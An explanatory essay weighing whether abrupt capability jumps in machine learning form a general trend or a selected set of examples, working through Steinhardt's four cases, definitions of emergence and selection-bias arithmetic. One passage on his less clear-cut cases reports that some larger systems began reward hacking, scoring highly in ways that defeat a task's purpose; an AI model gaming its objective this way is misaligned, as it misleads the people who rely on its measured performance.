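# Are abrupt capability jumps in machine learning a general trend or selected examples?

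## The claim and what it would mean for it to be true

In machine learning, a capability jump is a gain in a system's measured ability that is much larger than the earlier trend predicted for the same increase in size or training. Researchers have reported many such jumps since the early 2020s, mostly in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They disagree about how common the jumps are and how many of them result from the way researchers score the systems. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made an influential case in January 2022 that machine learning systems acquire qualitatively new abilities as they grow and that people should expect more surprises of this kind. He relied mainly on four historical examples.

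### How researchers train and measure a model

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network and slightly adjusts the parameters to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. Each adjustment is one training step. A language model trains on text, and its task is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Nobody programs the rules of grammar or arithmetic into it. Developers specify how the network learns and then have to test the finished model to find out what it can do, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

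Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text that it did not see in training, with lower loss meaning better prediction. At each position the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text. The loss at a position is 0.69 if the model gives the right token a probability of one half, and 2.30 if it gives a probability of one tenth.

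Scale is whatever developers increase to get a better model: parameters, training data, computation or training steps. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss falls smoothly as scale grows. When neither data nor computation holds the model back, their formula for the loss *L* of a model with *N* parameters is roughly

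*L(N)* = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.84. The formula plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Researchers call this kind of fitted formula a scaling law. Later work has superseded the exact numbers, as CSET notes, but the general pattern still holds. Zhao (2026) cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism.

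A five percent fall in loss doesn't show whether a model has learned to add three-digit numbers. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) argues that scaling laws generally predict only the loss, and that it is largely impossible to predict when a model will start to show a specific skill. Researchers measure skills with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, or metric. Exact match is a strict metric that gives credit only if the whole answer is right, so 578 earns nothing when the sum is 579. A continuous metric gives partial credit, for example by recording the probability that the model assigned to the right answer.

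Researchers then plot each model's score against its scale. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) shows such a plot for three-digit addition by GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI built in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 percent of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8 percent, and the version with 175 billion got 80 percent.

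The scores look like a hockey stick when plotted this way, partly because the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so every tenfold increase in parameters takes up the same width. A logarithmic axis suits scaling laws, but it compresses the right-hand end of the plot. Between 13 and 175 billion parameters, accuracy rose by an average of less than half a point for each billion added. OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between those two sizes, so the scores are not enough to tell whether accuracy jumped at some point in that range or rose steadily.

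Such plots also assume that the models differ mainly in scale, an assumption that has become less safe. Developers also refine models after pretraining, which they call post-training, and can let them compute for longer before answering. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that recent gains come increasingly from these two sources. Its example of a sudden leap is the addition of large numbers, where performance rose sharply once people prompted models to work step by step. Such a leap is real for the user, but it is poor evidence about the effects of scale.

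### What Steinhardt claimed

Steinhardt's examples cover several decades. Cheaper storage in the 1980s and 1990s made it practical for programs to learn from large collections of data, an idea people had discussed since the 1950s. Faster computers and bigger datasets later allowed deep neural networks, which do badly with little computing power or data, to overtake simpler methods. GPT-2 and GPT-3 turned out to be capable of few-shot learning, which means doing a task from a handful of examples in the prompt, although nobody had trained them for it. In 2021, researchers described grokking, in which a network first gets its training examples right and only many training steps later starts to get new ones right.

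He dated the four cases to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and concluded that trends would break more and more often. In a footnote, he conceded that the list probably suffered from recency effects and from selection bias, where cases are included because they show the effect. He still expected the point to survive a more carefully drawn list, and he offered to bet on further cases. In a follow-up post, he wrote more bluntly that extrapolating from four data points was sketchy, and that it was hard to tell whether they were the start of a trend or whether someone had picked them to tell a story. To address this, he looked at how common such changes are in other sciences, especially biology, and this moved his views about as much as the four examples had.

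### Three properties under one word

Steinhardt calls what the examples have in common emergence, a qualitative change that results from a quantitative increase in scale. The change can be sudden or gradual. His examples from outside computing include uranium, which sustains a nuclear reaction only when enough of it is close together, and the division of labour, which deepens gradually as a population grows. He reserved the term "phase transition" for the sharp cases. He had already made the same distinction in an October 2021 essay, *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, where he wrote that new behaviour often, but not always, appears quickly at some threshold. But he departed from it in the later argument when dating his four examples, calling them all phase transitions, including the move to learning from data, which stretched over the 1980s and 1990s.

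In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) narrowed Steinhardt's definition. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they conclude that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a plot, the score stays near random guessing up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above it. Their conclusion holds for extrapolating that score, because if every small model scores zero, a line through the zeros predicts another zero. Some other measurement, such as a continuous metric on the same task, could still give a good forecast.

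CSET points out that the formal definition includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although Wei and colleagues' argument depends on both. Taken literally, the definition would also cover abilities that develop gradually, such as the skills a professional basketball player has gained since the age of five.

Later papers define emergence in different ways. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) cites a review of around 100 papers, most of which equate emergence with discontinuous appearance. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also treats abruptness as part of the meaning, and so asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if it looks smooth under a finer metric. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues mentions only that the ability is unexpected and hard to predict. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) objects that definitions like that of Wei and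 colleagues falsely suggest that only unpredictable abilities are emergent. It adds that if people had only ever trained large models, every ability would have come easily, and nobody would know that small models fail.

These definitions mix three properties: a new kind of ability, a sudden rise, and a rise that nobody could forecast. Each can occur without the other two, as the invented scores below show. Each model has roughly three times as many parameters as the one to its left (B stands for billion). The forecast is the best prediction of the largest model's score that anyone could have made, by any method, when only the three smallest models existed.

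| Task (score in percent) | 1B | 3B | 10B | 30B | 100B | 300B | Forecast for 300B | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a rare language | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 50 | New ability only |
| Answering chemistry questions | 40 | 41 | 42 | 43 | 80 | 81 | 80 | Sudden rise only |
| Summarising reports | 40 | 40 | 40 | 46 | 53 | 61 | 40 | Unforeseeable rise only |
| Multiplying long numbers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 62 | 0 | All three |

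The smallest model cannot translate the rare language at all and the largest gets half the test right, but the scores rise steadily enough that extending a straight line would have predicted the improvement. In chemistry, every model had some ability, and then the score nearly doubled in one step. A forecast based on the earlier scores would have missed this jump, but one based on a smoother measure predicted it correctly. Summarising improved gradually, by at most eight points at a time, but the improvement began only after the forecast, and there was no sign of it in the first three models' results.

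Only chemistry and multiplication contain jumps. Translation has no jump, but it satisfies Steinhardt's definition of emergence and even the literal wording of the definition by Wei and colleagues. Showing that emergence is common is therefore not enough to show that jumps are common. Novelty is also the hardest of these properties to establish from scores, because a model can score zero under exact match even when its answers are nearly right.

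### Three readings of "general trend"

The term "general trend" is just as vague, but it can mean that most abilities arrive by jumps. To check this, we would need the base rate, which is the share of all examined tasks that show a jump. Steinhardt didn't give this rate, and it can't be calculated from a list of only positive cases.

The claim can also mean that jumps are becoming more frequent. Steinhardt inferred this from his dates, which are about twenty years, five years and one year apart. Showing it requires a rate, such as jumps per year or per tenfold increase in computation, and observers who looked equally hard in every period. The second condition is difficult to meet because researchers in 2021 had far more models and benchmarks to look at than researchers in 1995.

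The claim can also mean only that more jumps will come. Steinhardt's offer to bet concerned this version. In his October 2021 essay, he expected new behaviours to emerge routinely, some of them quite suddenly, which commits him to little more than this. One further jump anywhere would make the claim true, so it is informative only if someone specifies how many jumps and by when.

One reading of the claim can be true while another is false. Suppose researchers track 1,000 tasks, and each year 20 of them show a jump. Jumps keep occurring, but they are neither typical nor increasingly frequent. If the yearly count went from 5 to 10 to 20, jumps would be getting more frequent but would still be rare. If 600 tasks jumped every year, jumps would be the normal route to a new ability, but they would not be getting more frequent.

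### Why it matters

Most forecasts of AI progress extend a measured trend, and most safety testing examines a model that already exists. Both work well if the next model is a somewhat better version of the current one. Steinhardt thought that frequent emergence undermines both, and that people should also reason about failures that no present system shows. He still accepted some extrapolation, since he also thought that empirical findings often generalize surprisingly far.

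According to Ganguli and colleagues, developers can predict a bigger model's loss well enough to justify spending large sums on it, but not which specific abilities it will have. They compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a single day. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* compares paying for the next increase in scale to buying a mystery box. If the new model turns out to be skilled at breaking into computer systems, an example that both Steinhardt and CSET use, the people who defend those systems may have no time to prepare.

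How bad this is depends on which of the properties is present. If the chemistry questions in the table had measured a dangerous skill, the developers would have known from the forecast to expect it before they trained the model that had it. They had no warning of the change in the summaries, but they could have noticed it in two intermediate models and responded. A developer who tested the 30-billion-parameter model on long multiplication and found no ability would have learned nothing about whether the next model could do it.

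Researchers still dispute how often that last situation arises. Bengio and colleagues report disagreement over how unpredictable the jumps are. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, since sharp changes also appear in continuous metrics and within single training runs.

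## The four historical examples, one by one

Steinhardt described each of his four examples in a paragraph or two. The papers and price records behind them are detailed enough to examine what grew in each case, what changed, how fast it changed, how many measurements cover the change, and what else was different by then. The answers differ a good deal between cases, and "phase transition" describes some of them poorly.

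### Cheaper storage and the turn to learning

In the oldest example, the amount of data a laboratory could afford to keep increased. By Steinhardt's figures, a gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, in 2021 dollars. *Hard Drive Prices Over Time* (2011), a blog post with a longer series, gives $300,000 for 1981, $50,000 for 1987 and $10,000 for 1990, which is close enough to Steinhardt's figures for this purpose.

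These prices show no jump. *Costs of information storage* (2015), a page from the research group AI Impacts, reports that storage became about ten times cheaper every 4.6 years between 1955 and 2015. At that pace, prices would fall roughly ninetyfold in nine years. The prices in the blog post fell only thirtyfold between 1981 and 1990, so storage got cheaper more slowly than usual in the decade when machine learning became established. The steepest fall, a thousandfold, came afterwards, between 1990 and 2000.

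In this example, the main approach to building AI changed. Steinhardt's evidence comes mostly from machine translation. Warren Weaver proposed statistical methods for it in 1949, and in 1988 IBM published its first statistical model, which could not yet translate. *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988) described a project less than a year old and reported only intermediate results, such as lists of likely English equivalents for French words.

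Two years later the same group had a working system, which Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990) described in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*. It learned from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which by law exist in both English and French. For instance, it learned that "hear" usually corresponds to "bravo", because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking members shout "Bravo!" The researchers had it translate 73 new French sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 1,000 English words, and judged 48 percent of the translations reasonable. This was a promising result for a new method, but not much of a jump in performance.

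It is also unclear how much of the delay since 1949 came from the price of storage. Brown and colleagues blamed weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text. They wrote that by 1990 computers were five orders of magnitude faster than in 1950, and large collections of text were easy to get. They also had methods that had already worked in speech recognition, including an algorithm from the 1970s that let them estimate word correspondences without anyone marking them by hand.

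A rough calculation suggests that storage mattered but did not rule the work out. The part of the system that judged whether a sentence was good English learned from 12 million words. At six characters a word, storing that text would have cost about $22,000 at the blog's 1981 disk price, which IBM could have afforded. Storing the group's whole collection, with about 100 million words in each language, would have cost about $360,000. But the group used only about one percent of its data to estimate the translation part of the system. Cheaper disks probably made this work possible sooner, but it is hard to separate their effect from that of faster computers and digital text.

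The price series has many points, but Steinhardt gives no series for the outcome, such as the share of AI systems each year that learned from data. The few dates he gives suggest a gradual change. IBM's first model appeared in 1988, and MNIST, the small set of handwritten digits he uses to illustrate how cheap storage had become, appeared in 1998. He dates the transition to around 1995, between the two.

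### Faster computers and deep neural networks

In the second example, deep neural networks overtook simpler methods once data and computing power were plentiful. Steinhardt argues that researchers in 1990 could not have seen this reversal because they could not have tried a network as big as AlexNet on a dataset as big as ImageNet.

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures. From 2010 it was used in a yearly contest in which programs had five guesses to name what each picture showed. The best entry in 2010 got 28.2 percent of the pictures wrong, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, and every entry in 2011 got at least 25 percent wrong. In 2012 AlexNet got 16.4 percent wrong. The best error rate therefore fell by at most 3.2 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 and by at least 8.6 from 2011 to 2012.

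Whether that was a jump depends on the earlier trend, which covers only two years. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the gain in years of progress at the earlier rate. The gain was three years if error rates normally fall in a straight line. But going from 2 to 1 percent error is surely harder than going from 50 to 49 percent, so the group also tried two other scales. The gain was four years on a logarithmic scale and six years using one divided by the error rate. All three are below the ten years the group was looking for in this study, but they are still large gains for a single contest.

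Researchers changed their methods faster than the scores alone would suggest. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, a blog post that plots contest results, notes that only one or two entries used deep learning in 2012 and almost all did a year later. This shows a sudden change in what researchers did, but it is weaker evidence that a network's abilities change suddenly as it grows, because the contest compared finished systems and nobody entered AlexNet in a range of sizes.

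The winning system differed from its rivals in more than scale. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced AlexNet, describes a network with 60 million parameters. It also describes a type of artificial neuron that made training faster, an efficient program for running the network on graphics chips, and a new way to stop it from memorising its training pictures. These three features account for an unknown part of the gain.

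A reversal like this can happen without a jump in either method. Suppose a simple method scores 60, 65, 70 and 75 percent on four datasets, each ten times as big as the last, and a neural network scores 40, 55, 70 and 85 percent. Both improve at a constant rate with each tenfold increase in data. The best available score goes 60, 65, 70, 85, so it starts to rise three times as fast once the network catches up with the simple method and overtakes it. Researchers who tracked both methods could have predicted this. Researchers who used only the simple method until they had the biggest dataset, and then tried the network, would have seen their best score jump from 75 to 85 percent with no increase in data.

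Steinhardt also cites the history of machine translation after IBM. Neural networks built for translation replaced phrase-based systems, which relied on hand-designed features, and general language models adapted to the task later replaced those networks. He is right that this made years of specialised engineering obsolete. But he gives no scores for the successive systems, and the replacement happened in at least two steps. He dates the example to about 2015, three years after AlexNet, and that delay also fits a gradual spread between fields better than a single threshold.

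### Few-shot learning and the GPT-3 translation curve

Steinhardt showed scores at many model sizes for only one of the four examples, few-shot learning. He plotted how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 translate when the prompt contains a few example translations, and singled out a rise in GPT-3's score from 5 to 25 BLEU between 100 million and 400 million parameters.

BLEU measures how closely a machine's translation matches one made by a person. It counts how many of the machine's single words also appear in the human version, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the shares that match, the score is

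BLEU = 100 × *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

*B* lowers the score if the machine's translation is too short and is otherwise 1. Shares of 60, 35, 22 and 14 percent give a BLEU of about 28. If only 1 percent of the four-word sequences match and the other shares stay the same, the score drops to about 15. A translation can get many words right and still score badly, which matters when judging how sudden an improvement is.

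*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3, gives BLEU scores for eight model sizes and six translation directions. Steinhardt's numbers match those for French to English with 64 examples in the prompt. The table below shows these scores along with those for one example and for no examples, where the model gets only an instruction (M stands for million parameters).

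| Examples in the prompt | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5.0 | 25.5 | 28.5 | 31.1 | 33.7 | 34.9 | 36.6 | 39.2 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 26.3 | 29.0 | 30.5 | 30.2 | 33.7 |
| 0 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 20.6 | 15.1 | 21.8 | 21.2 |

So Steinhardt read the curve correctly, but *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes the same results as a smooth trend. Both descriptions are defensible for the row with 64 examples. The score rises by 20 points between the two smallest models and then by no more than 3 points at each later step, even the last, where the number of parameters grows thirteenfold. The other translation directions have the same shape, though the first step is smaller when the model translates out of English, at 9 points into German and less than 5 into Romanian.

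The big step is the first one, and there is no earlier trend to compare it with because OpenAI tested nothing smaller than 125 million parameters. We can't tell from two points whether the curve was flat below that size and then shot up, or had been climbing for some time, with the steep part of an ordinary S-shaped curve falling between the two smallest models.

The bottom row is better evidence of a jump than the row Steinhardt chose. Without examples, the four smallest models all score below 4, and the next one scores 20.6. Extrapolating from the first four would have badly underestimated the fifth. The same jump occurs in five of the six directions, at the same model size. But in all five, the next larger model scores 4 to 8 points lower, which is odd if translation skill simply appeared at some scale. The score may partly reflect whether a model understands from the instruction alone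 that it should translate. The 350M model supports this guess, since it scores 2.5 with no examples and 25.5 with 64. It could evidently translate some French but not act on the instruction alone.

Researchers also disagree about whether learning from examples in the prompt was new in GPT-3. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University called this ability emergent, saying that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had it and GPT-2, with 1.5 billion, did not. Steinhardt said both models had it. Some early readers of the GPT-3 paper went further and argued that its results merely continued trends already visible in GPT-2.

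OpenAI's own scores count against Bommasani and colleagues' comparison. A GPT-3 model with 1.3 billion parameters, slightly smaller than the largest GPT-2, reached 31.1 BLEU from 64 examples. If GPT-2 was much worse at this, size cannot be the reason. The training text is a more likely reason, since GPT-3 learned from more text, about 7 percent of it in languages other than English. Steinhardt accepted that the size at which an ability appears varies with the training data, but thought this did not undermine his point. His point that nobody had trained the models to learn from examples does hold, but the dependence on training data weakens the idea that a particular scale brought the ability about.

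### Grokking

Steinhardt's fourth example concerns the length of a model's training rather than its size. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to fill in the gaps in mathematical tables. One table was for division modulo 97, where the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. Here 3 divided by 2 is 50, because 2 times 50 is 100, which is 3 more than 97.

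The full table has 9,312 entries. The researchers trained the network on a random half of them and tested it on the rest. They replaced every number with an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 4 comes after 3. The network could either memorise the training entries or learn the pattern that connects them, and only the pattern would help with the test entries.

The network got nearly all the training entries right in fewer than 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the missing entries stayed near chance, about 1 percent, until around 100,000 steps, then rose to nearly 100 percent by around a million. Someone watching only the training scores would have thought the network had finished learning long before then.

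The delay is remarkable, but the rise is less sudden than the usual plot suggests. Power and colleagues plotted training steps on a logarithmic axis, which compresses the later part of the run. On a linear axis, the delay would fill the first tenth of the plot and the rise could take up the other nine tenths. The headline figures do not show how much of the rise happened in a short part of that period.

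The researchers also chose the settings for this run to make the delay as clear as possible. They ran it for a million steps, ten times their usual limit, and switched off weight decay, a technique that keeps a network's parameters small. In their other experiments, weight decay more than halved the data the network needed compared with most other techniques they tried.

Grokking was typical only when the training set was barely big enough. With more data, accuracy on the training entries and accuracy on the missing ones rose closer together in time. On a different table, for ways of reordering five objects, the researchers tested training sets that made up roughly 25 to 30 percent of the table. In that range, each percentage point of the table they removed from the training set increased the number of steps the network needed by 40 to 50 percent. Compounded over five points, that is five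 to eight times as many steps. The network never found some patterns within the limit, even with 95 percent of the table to learn from.

Later researchers showed that grokking also occurs outside these tables and can be avoided when learning them. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on mathematical tables. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in methods that don't use neural networks, including linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent to data. They could also induce it by adding irrelevant information to the training data. Delayed learning can therefore occur in many settings, but how often it does depends on researchers' choices.

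Power and colleagues used a network with about 400,000 parameters in all of these experiments. GPT-3 had more than 400,000 times as many. The experiments are good evidence that a network can improve long after it seems to have finished learning, but because the network's size never changed, they provide no evidence about what happens when developers build a larger one.

### The less clear-cut examples

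Steinhardt also listed several findings that he thought less clear-cut and left out of his count. Two of them resemble cases already discussed. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, acquired many chess concepts at around 32,000 training steps, so the quantity that grew was again training time. Instruction tuning, or further training a language model on tasks phrased as instructions, made small models worse and large models better. Like the reversal in image recognition, this does not require a jump, because an effect that rose steadily from minus 5 points to plus 5 as models grew would also change from harmful to helpful.

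The other three concern model size more directly. Gopher, a DeepMind language model, began to use background text at larger sizes on FEVER, a test of checking factual claims. Some systems began reward hacking at larger sizes, which means they earned a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Steinhardt wrote that this only sometimes happened abruptly. Reward hacking is the only item on either list that describes a new way of going wrong, which was the kind of surprise that worried him most.

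GPT-3's arithmetic comes last, and it is probably better evidence of a jump than the translation scores that made the main list. The previous section described three-digit addition, where the rise fell in the wide gap between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. The scores for two-digit addition in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* are more informative, because the steep part came earlier:

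| | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit sums right (percent) | 2.0 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100 |

Accuracy rose by 10 points over the first six models, while the number of parameters grew more than fiftyfold. It then rose by 44 points, to 55 percent, when that number doubled. This time there is an earlier trend, and extrapolating it would have given a figure far below that. Accuracy on two-digit subtraction also rose sharply between the same two models, from 14 to 52 percent. OpenAI's researchers wrote of a "significant jump" in arithmetic, though they placed it at the largest model.

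Memorised answers explain very little of it. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems and found only 17. They also noticed that wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, a mistake that makes sense only if the model was attempting the calculation. A stronger objection is that they scored the answers by exact match, which can make steady progress look abrupt. Scores on the paper's word puzzles, such as solving anagrams, mostly grew smoothly with model size instead, and no model learned to reverse the letters of a word.

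The four main examples appear again in the final table. Its last column covers only measurements of the ability itself, so the long record of storage prices does not count.

| Example | What grew | Was the change sudden? | Is it about model size? | More than a few measurements? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage and learning | Affordable data | No, it took a decade or more | No | No, only a few dates |
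| Computation and neural networks | Computation, data and network size together | Partly: AlexNet gained three to six years of progress at once, but the wider shift took longer | Partly | No, two earlier contests |
| Few-shot learning | Parameters | Unclear: one large step between the two smallest models, then steady gains | Yes, though training data also matters | Yes, eight model sizes |
| Grokking | Training steps | Yes on a logarithmic axis, less clearly on an ordinary one | No | Yes, throughout the training run |

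## What four chosen cases can and cannot show

Even if all four of Steinhardt's examples were clear jumps, how much they reveal about machine learning in general would depend on how he chose them. Four jumps drawn at random from all the developments in the field would be strong evidence of a trend. They would be very weak evidence if he had searched many developments for ones that fit, and readers can't tell from the list alone which he did.

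### How much selection costs

Some invented numbers show how big the difference is. Say that jumps are either common, occurring in 30 percent of developments, or rare, occurring in 2 percent. A researcher draws four developments at random, and all four turn out to be jumps. The probability of this is

0.3⁴ = 0.0081 if jumps are common

0.02⁴ = 0.00000016 if jumps are rare

The result is therefore 0.0081 / 0.00000016 = 15⁴ = 50,625 times as likely if jumps are common. Someone who had put the odds at 10 to 1 against jumps being common would now be almost certain that they are.

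Now suppose that the researcher reads about 200 developments and writes up four jumps. If jumps are common, there are about 60 to choose from, and finding four is practically guaranteed. If jumps are rare, there are 200 × 0.02 = 4 on average, so the researcher still has a good chance. The probability of finding exactly *k* jumps is

*P(k)* = C(200, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(200 − *k*)

where C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* developments out of 200. This gives 0.018 for no jumps, 0.072 for one, 0.146 for two and 0.196 for three. These add up to about 0.43, which leaves a probability of 0.57 that there are at least four. The evidence favours common jumps by only 1 / 0.57, or less than 2 to 1. Someone who began at 10 to 1 against would move from a probability of 9 percent to one of 15 percent.

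The table shows how quickly the evidence loses its value as the search gets wider.

| Developments searched | Chance of finding four jumps if common | Chance if rare | Odds in favour of common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.000016% | 50,625 to 1 |
| 20 | 89% | 0.06% | 1,500 to 1 |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 1.8% | 56 to 1 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 14% | 7 to 1 |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 57% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 96% | 1.04 to 1 |

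Steinhardt didn't say how many developments he considered, and probably couldn't have, since such a search draws mostly on what a researcher happens to have read over the years. Two hundred is a plausible guess for a list that goes back to the 1980s, since the GPT-3 paper alone includes six translation directions, several kinds of arithmetic and a set of word puzzles.

The top row is also too favourable to his list. Multiplying the same factor four times assumes that the cases are independent, but both older examples depended on cheaper hardware, and GPT-3 is a deep neural network. The row also assumes that all four cases are really jumps. If only two are, the odds fall from 50,625:1 to about 115:1, even if the cases were drawn at random.

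The same four jumps also support very different estimates of the base rate, depending on how they were selected. If four developments were drawn at random and all were jumps, the 95 percent lower bound on the share of developments that are jumps would be 47 percent, because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. If the four were instead the only jumps among 200 random developments, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.5 to 5 percent. If they were chosen from a larger number of jumps, they would set no upper limit on the share.

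Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this kind of selection in a neighbouring field in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*. They ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 standard datasets, then checked how high each method could rank when only some of the datasets were reported. With four datasets, a typical number for papers in that field, six of the 13 methods could rank first and ten could rank in the top three. With six datasets, ten could still rank in the top three.

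A longer list therefore only partly solves the problem. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), a paper on a public collection of test datasets, demonstrates how a worthless idea can look good on twenty of them when researchers pick those twenty for that purpose. According to the paper, an outsider can hardly ever tell whether someone chose the cases before or after seeing the results. Nothing suggests that Steinhardt picked his cases to mislead, and he raised the problem himself. But an honest author who remembers striking events better than dull ones will also produce a skewed list.

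### Are the jumps speeding up?

Steinhardt's four dates, 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, are very little evidence that jumps are becoming more frequent, but they are enough for a rough test. Suppose that jumps happened at a constant rate from the start of 1990 to January 2022, when Steinhardt (2022), in *future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, published the list. The last seven years make up 7/32, or 0.219, of that period. The probability that at least three of the four dates fall in them is

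4 × 0.219³ × 0.781 + 0.219⁴ = 0.035

A probability of 3.5 percent would usually be reasonable evidence against a constant rate, but it is weaker evidence here because nobody would have picked a seven-year window without seeing the dates. Seven years is just long enough to reach back to 2015. If the rate were constant, the probability of at least as many dates in the window as the list has would be 12 percent for the last five years and 9 percent for the last ten.

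A standard method called the Laplace test avoids the choice of a cut-off by using the average date. Engineers use it to check whether a machine is breaking down more often as it ages. Lindqvist (2014), in *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis*, gives worked examples of the formula, which for *n* events in a period of length *τ* is

*W* = (sum of the event times − *nτ*/2) / (*τ* × √(*n*/12))

The four events happened 5, 25, 30 and 31 years after 1990, which add up to 91. If the rate is constant, the expected sum is 4 × 16 = 64, so *W* = 27 / 18.5 = 1.46. A value at least this high would come up about 7 percent of the time if the rate is constant.

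The starting year and the dates of the events are also free choices. Starting the period in 1980 lowers the 7 percent to 2.5 percent and strengthens the case for an acceleration. But if 2015 is replaced with 2012, the year AlexNet won, only two of the four events fall in the last seven years. The probability of at least two doing so is 21 percent, compared with 3.5 percent for at least three.

These figures assume that a jump in 1993 was as likely to be listed as one in 2021. Suppose jumps came at a constant rate, but an author is three times as likely to think of one from the last seven years as an older one. The probability that at least three of the four dates are from those seven years is then 25 percent.

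Growth in research has an even larger effect. If the amount of research doubled every five years and a fixed share of it produced jumps, 63 percent of the period's research would fall in the last seven years. The probability that at least three of the four dates were recent would then be 52 percent, so a cluster like Steinhardt's would be slightly more likely than not. In this case jumps really would be getting more frequent per year, and people would be right to prepare for more of them. But they would make up the same share of new developments as before, and the increase would last only as long as research kept growing.

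### The prior from other sciences

Steinhardt responded to the shortage of cases by looking for a prior, a view of how likely something is before considering the evidence at hand. In *More Is Different for AI*, the overview of his series of posts, he called emergence commonplace in physics, biology and economics, and concluded that people should expect more of it in machine learning. He saw the four cases mainly as confirmation.

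His examples range from biology to manufacturing. A gecko can walk up walls because its feet have tiny structures, each made of many protein molecules, and a scaled-down version would not work. Molecules called siloles give off light when packed together but not alone. Even the simplest eyes need a huge number of cells, and a fruit fly, which can barely make out objects, has eyes with 16,000. Operating systems appeared only when computers became so fast that managing each task by hand was impractical, and mass production needed enough customers to pay for the factories.

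Steinhardt gave biology the most weight. He argued that evolution and neural network training are both optimisation processes, and that both combine simple parts into wholes that are hard to understand. This is a sensible way to reason from little data. If other sciences justified a prior probability of 50 percent that jumps are common in machine learning, the weak evidence from a search of 200 developments would raise it to 64 percent. Nearly all of that figure would come from the prior, so the estimate depends on whether the prior is sound.

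Steinhardt chose these examples in much the same way as the original four. He listed cases where more of something produced a qualitative change, but did not count cases where it didn't, such as adding water to a half-full bath. His choice of fields also favoured emergence, since he had written in October 2021 that it is most common in self-organising systems such as biology and economics. Selection is less of a problem here than in the machine learning list, however, because DNA, muscles and eyes are central to how animals work, and a biologist could easily add more examples. Emergence is unlikely to be rare in biology.

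The bigger weakness is that most of the examples are evidence of emergence rather than of jumps. An eye's vision, for instance, sharpens gradually as it gains cells. *Large Language Models and Emergence* points out that emergence in other sciences doesn't require abrupt change. A fluid's properties are emergent because physicists can describe the fluid by its pressure and total mass instead of tracking every molecule. The paper lists five conditions, at least some of which should hold for the term to apply, and only one involves a rapid or discontinuous change.

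*Large Language Models and Emergence* also separates physical systems from systems that adapt or learn. In a magnet or a liquid, many nearly identical parts follow the same simple rules, and complex behaviour comes from their interactions. In an organism or a language model, much of the complexity comes from the environment, and adaptation changes each part individually. This supports Steinhardt's preference for biology over physics. But the familiar sharp transitions, such as melting ice and nuclear chain reactions, come from physics, so the analogy to machine learning is weakest for the examples that would most help to establish jumps.

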